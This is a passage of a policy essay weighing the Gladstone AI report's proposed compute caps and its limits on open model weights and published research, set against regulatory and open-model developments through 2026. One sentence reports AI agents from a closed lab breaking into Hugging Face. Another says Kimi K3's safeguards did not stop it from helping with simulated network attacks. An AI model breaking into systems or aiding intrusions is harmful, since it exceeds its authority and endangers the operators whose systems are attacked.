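Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to match GPT-4 halves every year as algorithms become more efficient. A GPT-4 equivalent would fall below the banned tier after about 13 months and below Tier 3 after about four and a half years. After four years, the number of chips needed to train one in 18 months would have fallen from 1,100 to about 70.

The authors partly anticipated this objection. In their example, a model also enters Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, however little compute it took to train. But only developers of Tier 2 models would have to run the test, so an efficient enough model could stay below Tier 2 and not have to be tested. The breakout target is a better safeguard because it is a length of time, and a regulator who kept it at 18 months would lower the FLOP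 levels as methods improved.

That answers the complaint that a fixed number becomes outdated, since the authors never asked for one. Enforcement is the harder problem. Tracking everyone who owns 1,100 advanced chips is difficult but conceivable, while tracking everyone who owns 70 would mean monitoring universities and small businesses. The authors conceded this difficulty, but their plan does not resolve it.

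Readers discussing Mowshowitz's article also objected that a cap gives researchers a stronger reason to improve efficiency, since a lab that can't legally use more compute can best advance by getting more out of what it has. Another reader argued in Gladstone's favor that regulators seldom tighten a limit once it is in place, so they should begin with one that looks absurdly low, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. This is probably the best defense of the report's example levels, but it assumes that the agency wouldn't make the regular updates the authors were counting on.

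The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. These figures cover running models rather than training them, so the 13-fold rate doesn't belong in the breakout calculation. They matter because a compute cap limits how powerful a model anyone can train, but not how many copies people can afford to run afterward.

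### Rivals abroad and regulators at home

Mowshowitz thought the plan would "gravely harm American competitiveness" and drive AI development overseas if it used the levels in the example. He expected most of that development to go to Britain and other friendly countries, not to China. He expected his own higher levels to have very little effect.

By his account, the authors gave three answers to the worry about competitiveness. First, their rules would leave most American AI companies alone. Second, any slowdown at the frontier labs would be a consequence of no longer letting them impose their risks on everyone else. Third, better security would help the United States, because foreign rivals gain when they steal American models. The last point is a good argument for guarding model weights but not for a cap, since a country can protect its best models and keep building better ones.

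The authors acknowledged in their executive summary that excessive regulation might harm innovation and competitiveness. According to Time, they also warned that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and reduce American influence over the supply chain. This second admission is more damaging, because that influence is what would make a cap enforceable outside the United States. If a strict cap pushed buyers toward chips that the US government doesn't control, the cap would become harder to enforce.

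China is the hardest case. Mowshowitz asked why China would agree to international rules enforced by a club of American allies that excluded it, and he found nothing in the plan about what China might want in return. The United States could ignore China only if it had an overwhelming lead, and a severe limit on its own training runs would prevent it from building one unless it could also cut China off from chips almost completely.

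Under a cap on computing power that China hadn't joined, there would still be a strong foreign alternative to American models, as there was in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department shut off access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about cyber risk. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, it performed within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Zhipu must have trained the model well before the shutdown, so the American action didn't drive that work abroad.

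The plan also needs a competent regulator. Mowshowitz thought the best argument against regulating AI was that governments are bad at it, a point the authors hadn't addressed. Interest groups reshape a careful proposal on its way into law, officials don't carry it out as its designers intended, and later changes make it worse. Large companies that dislike the rules at first may learn to use them against smaller competitors.

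Edouard Harris's defense of the numbers makes this objection stronger. If the levels in the report are only examples, almost everything depends on the agency that picks the real ones, which could use its power to impose a bad limit as well as to correct one. Mowshowitz still preferred regulating compute to doing nothing. He feared that if dangerous models spread freely, governments would end up policing every device able to run one, which would be far more intrusive than supervising a few very large data centers.

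### What governments did instead

Responding to Time's summary of the recommendation in March 2024, Greg Allen of CSIS told the magazine that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap. He didn't expect the government to go beyond setting thresholds above which developers have added duties, unless there was "some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, people would have said the same about a reporting threshold, and that more shocks were coming.

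Allen has been right about the cap so far. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in January 2025. The laws that do use compute levels impose duties and leave training legal:

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, the same level at which Gladstone's example ban begins. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict a model's access to the market.
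- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same level. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

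The shock that Allen mentioned may have come in 2026, when AI systems became much better at hacking. The federal response was stronger than his description of existing policy suggested. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

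This looks a little like the licensing half of Gladstone's plan, without the agency or the act of Congress. It is still far from a cap, because officials intervened over what finished models could do and didn't forbid anyone to train a larger one. The system also has gaps that Gladstone wanted to close. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that the voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models.

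Some proposals have gone further. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "pacing the frontier". The power to shut down a dangerous system resembles the emergency powers in Gladstone's plan more than the plan's cap on computing power, because using that power depends on evidence about a particular system.

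The authors' later position is less clear. In a 2025 comment, Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing words such as "extinction" and even "AGI" in the 2024 report. He wrote that whole government offices took AGI seriously by 2025, whereas in 2023 one might have found a single person who did. He didn't say whether he would still limit training compute.

The brothers' 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, considered how the United States could securely pursue AI far more capable than people. A cap near GPT-4's level would have made such a project illegal unless the government exempted it. The brothers may have been planning for a country that had already decided against a cap, so the 2025 report doesn't amount to a retraction of their proposal for one.

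## Objections to restricting open models and published research

A compute cap would have applied only to the few companies able to train the largest models. The plan's ideas for restricting model weights and published research would also have affected university labs, small businesses and hobbyists. People who build open models were among the first to object.

### What the two proposals covered

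The report asked the authorities to "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violations. Meta stood to lose the most from such a ban. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* noted that Meta's planned Llama 3 would probably be an open model on GPT-4's level.

By Mowshowitz's account, the plan would make developers strictly liable for harm, though they could gain protection by volunteering for the duties of Tier 3. Neither option suits smaller developers who publish weights, because they can't supervise what strangers do with their models, and the Tier 3 security duties would presumably rule out publishing the weights.

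The second proposal, that a new agency could explore blocking research on algorithmic efficiency, responds to a real problem. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an "access effect" in which more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance as training becomes more efficient. Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a submission to the US government, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, an actor that would need 18 months to match GPT-4 if it started today would need about four months with the same chips if it started 18 months from now.

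Mowshowitz says the authors were concerned that such research often happens outside the major labs, and that they mentioned three examples:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. It spares the developer from building a second model to score answers. A publication ban would have denied small teams a cheap way to improve a model's behavior.
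- AutoGPT, the program for working through tasks in steps, was free to download. A ban would have kept it off the internet, although the OpenAI models it relied on were already on sale.
- FlashAttention gets its speed by having a chip spend less time moving data in and out of memory. Without the paper, everyone except its inventors would have gone on training more slowly.

Two of these three aren't strictly gains in algorithmic efficiency. FlashAttention performs roughly the same operations in less time, and AutoGPT does not train models. So a rule that covered all three would have to cover most research that makes AI more useful.

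Control over publication would also have to cover very small projects. The experiments behind FlashAttention took roughly 6 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in about 18 days. No compute threshold could cover work that small, so the Gladstone authors were right to think that only control over publication would. But the agency would have to review papers by anyone with one good chip. Such control would also hold back safety work. Stability AI lists "direct policy optimization", apparently a slip for direct preference optimization (DPO), among the techniques developers use to make models safer before release.

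Mowshowitz understood why the authors wanted such controls but thought they were pushing too far. This proposal is the weakest in the plan, even though it would only have an agency explore the controls.

### The case for open models

William Falcon is chief executive of Lightning AI, which runs an open-source platform for AI developers. In a post on X that VentureBeat quotes, he wrote that "according to TIME" open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event, and called this "very silly". Time had reported Gladstone's warning that AI in general might threaten human extinction in the worst case, not that open-source AI would cause it. It described the recommendation on model weights separately.

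Falcon added that closed AI was more likely to cause such an event. The authors might partly agree, since they worry about loss of control mainly at the frontier labs, most of which keep their best weights private. That is a good reason to regulate closed labs too, as the plan would have done, but it doesn't show that open models are safe.

Stability AI states the position much more fully in its submission, which lists Ben Brooks as the contact. Its arguments deserve an answer even though the company had an obvious stake, having built its business around open models such as Stable Diffusion.

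Outsiders can look for flaws in an open model and test repairs themselves, whereas with a closed model they may have to trust the developer. Open models also save people the cost of training their own. The submission puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and of training a new 70-billion-parameter model at nearly $5 million, and few universities or small firms could afford even the smaller sum. By early 2024, 4,560 outside developers had released more than 12,000 variants of Meta's Llama models. One research team used an open Stability AI model to reconstruct what a person was seeing from as little as an hour of brain scans. A hospital or public agency can also run an open model on its own machines and keep its data private.

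If nobody may publish strong models, all these people depend on a few companies, which can change their prices or terms at will. Stability AI feared that AI would repeat the history of social media, with a few firms running systems that outsiders can't inspect.

Open weights allow less scrutiny than the scrutiny argument suggests. They usually come without the training data, so researchers can test what a model does more easily than they can find out why. James Landay of Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough*, calls open weights "progress" but thinks science needs more. The arguments about cost and dependence are stronger, because even a well-run closed company can't give its customers as much control as open weights do.

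The submission also criticizes Gladstone's plan by name in a footnote. It counts at least 250 open models that would have needed a license under the plan's test score threshold of 70%. The plan gave that score only as an example, as it did with the compute levels, but the count shows how many models a regulator could require licenses for by choosing a similar score.

The submission's legal objection would apply at any level. American export rules generally don't apply to published technology, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* a federal appeals court held in 1999 that requiring a mathematician to get a license before publishing encryption code violated the First Amendment. The precedent is weaker than the submission suggests, because the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules. Model weights are also harder to defend as speech than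 code that people write and read. Research papers are plainly speech, so the objection is strongest against the proposal on publishing research.

### What Edouard Harris answered

Harris told Time that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid recommending restrictions. According to Mowshowitz, the report rejects one alternative, controlling how people distribute or use open models, because it doesn't work.

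He favored restricting release mainly because anyone with a model's weights can strip out its safeguards easily and cheaply, and because the developer can't take the weights back. He told VentureBeat that if someone retrains a published model as a weapon, "you just take the damage."

The first reason seriously weakens Stability AI's account of how to prevent misuse. The company describes four layers of defense: developers train models to behave safely, the services that host them filter requests, the law punishes abusers, and platforms such as social networks detect harmful material. Someone who downloads the weights can undo the safety training and avoid the filters by running the model privately. The law and the platforms would remain, and they may be enough for deepfakes but would act too late against a pathogen.

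The release of an open model can't be undone, which is a good reason not to wait for proof of harm, since by then the model will have been widely copied. But that reason alone would count against publishing any model at all. Harris avoided that conclusion by saying that the balance shifts toward risk as models grow more powerful. He couldn't say at what point the risk becomes too great, and in the same interview he said that nobody yet knew how to work out how dangerous someone could make an open model. A criminal ban needs a threshold that developers can identify before they cross it.

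He said he wanted to "continue to scale up open-access releases safely and securely", so he may have had a temporary restriction in mind. A temporary ban would do less harm to research, but researchers would still lose access to the strongest models while it lasted. Neither of his reasons addresses the power the ban would give the few companies that held those models.

Greg Allen of CSIS sympathized with the worry that open models make the risks harder to manage, but he said an American ban would be hard to enforce against developers abroad. He asked Time whether open-source developers would simply go to Europe.

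Allen's question is harder to answer if nobody can recall a released model, because one release in a country without a ban then defeats the ban everywhere. The authors proposed extending the same rules to other countries through international law and control of the chip supply. But a company abroad was already publishing strong models in 2023. Stability AI notes that an institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government released an open model that beat GPT-3.5 about ten months after the closed model appeared.

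### Open models since 2025

In July 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that had received Stability AI's comments, published a report on models with widely available weights. According to a summary by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting these models and said the government should watch for new risks.

Allen's worry was right in substance, but the competition came from Chinese developers, who had no need to move. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, approached the performance of the best American models in July 2026. American firms were already building on earlier Kimi models. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026),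 the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its AI agent.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company couldn't simply scale up compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." This supports the authors' fear that efficiency would gradually weaken chip controls. It also suggests that an American ban on publishing efficiency research would achieve little, since Chinese companies can do the research themselves.

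A ban on American weights might even have helped Chinese developers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that in the month after Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, people downloaded it less than 5% as often as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss over the same period. Under Gladstone's rules, OpenAI might not have been free to publish gpt-oss.

The security evidence is more favorable to Gladstone. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company's network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had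 directed it and given it a way in. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping, so nobody had to remove them first. Help with breaking into weakly defended networks is a real drawback of openness, but it falls well short of the catastrophes that Gladstone used to justify prison terms.

Moonshot tried to reduce the risk while keeping the weights open. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. This is more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because refusal only hides a skill, while an attacker would have to teach the model a missing one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor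 had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company for a "frank account" of what it had done, but the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

### Rules based on danger

By July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry replied with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies as signatories. Falcon's Lightning AI, Google and OpenAI all signed. The letter repeats much of Stability AI's case and adds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also concedes Harris's central point, that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions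 are hard to trace or reverse.

The signers had commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) doubted the signers' stated reasons. Still, events had just supported their warning about depending on a few closed models. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) found many more American businesses talking about open alternatives. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer also belonged to a closed lab, OpenAI, which gives Falcon's remark about closed AI more weight than it had in 2024.

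But openness doesn't guarantee that power will spread. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench themselves, and that treating every model as either "open" or "closed" hides choices about which parts to share.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought a ban on their use by American businesses would miss attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US companies. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open rivals, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

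Amodei also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily favors defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defense would take years. Software companies can often release a fix within days, so evidence from cyberattacks may have little bearing on pathogens.

Testing for danger addresses the complaint that Gladstone's example levels would catch harmless models, but it doesn't eliminate bans on publishing weights. A company whose closed model fails can add filters, monitor its users and try again, but those measures don't work on weights that anyone can download. If an open model fails and its developer can't remove the dangerous ability, the only safe course is to keep the weights private. The test would also have to measure what the model could do after hostile retraining, and Harris said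 nobody knew how to measure that.

Amodei acknowledged that testing would need to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation might be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Gladstone's restrictions on weights also needed China's cooperation, and China would have had to give up much more under them.
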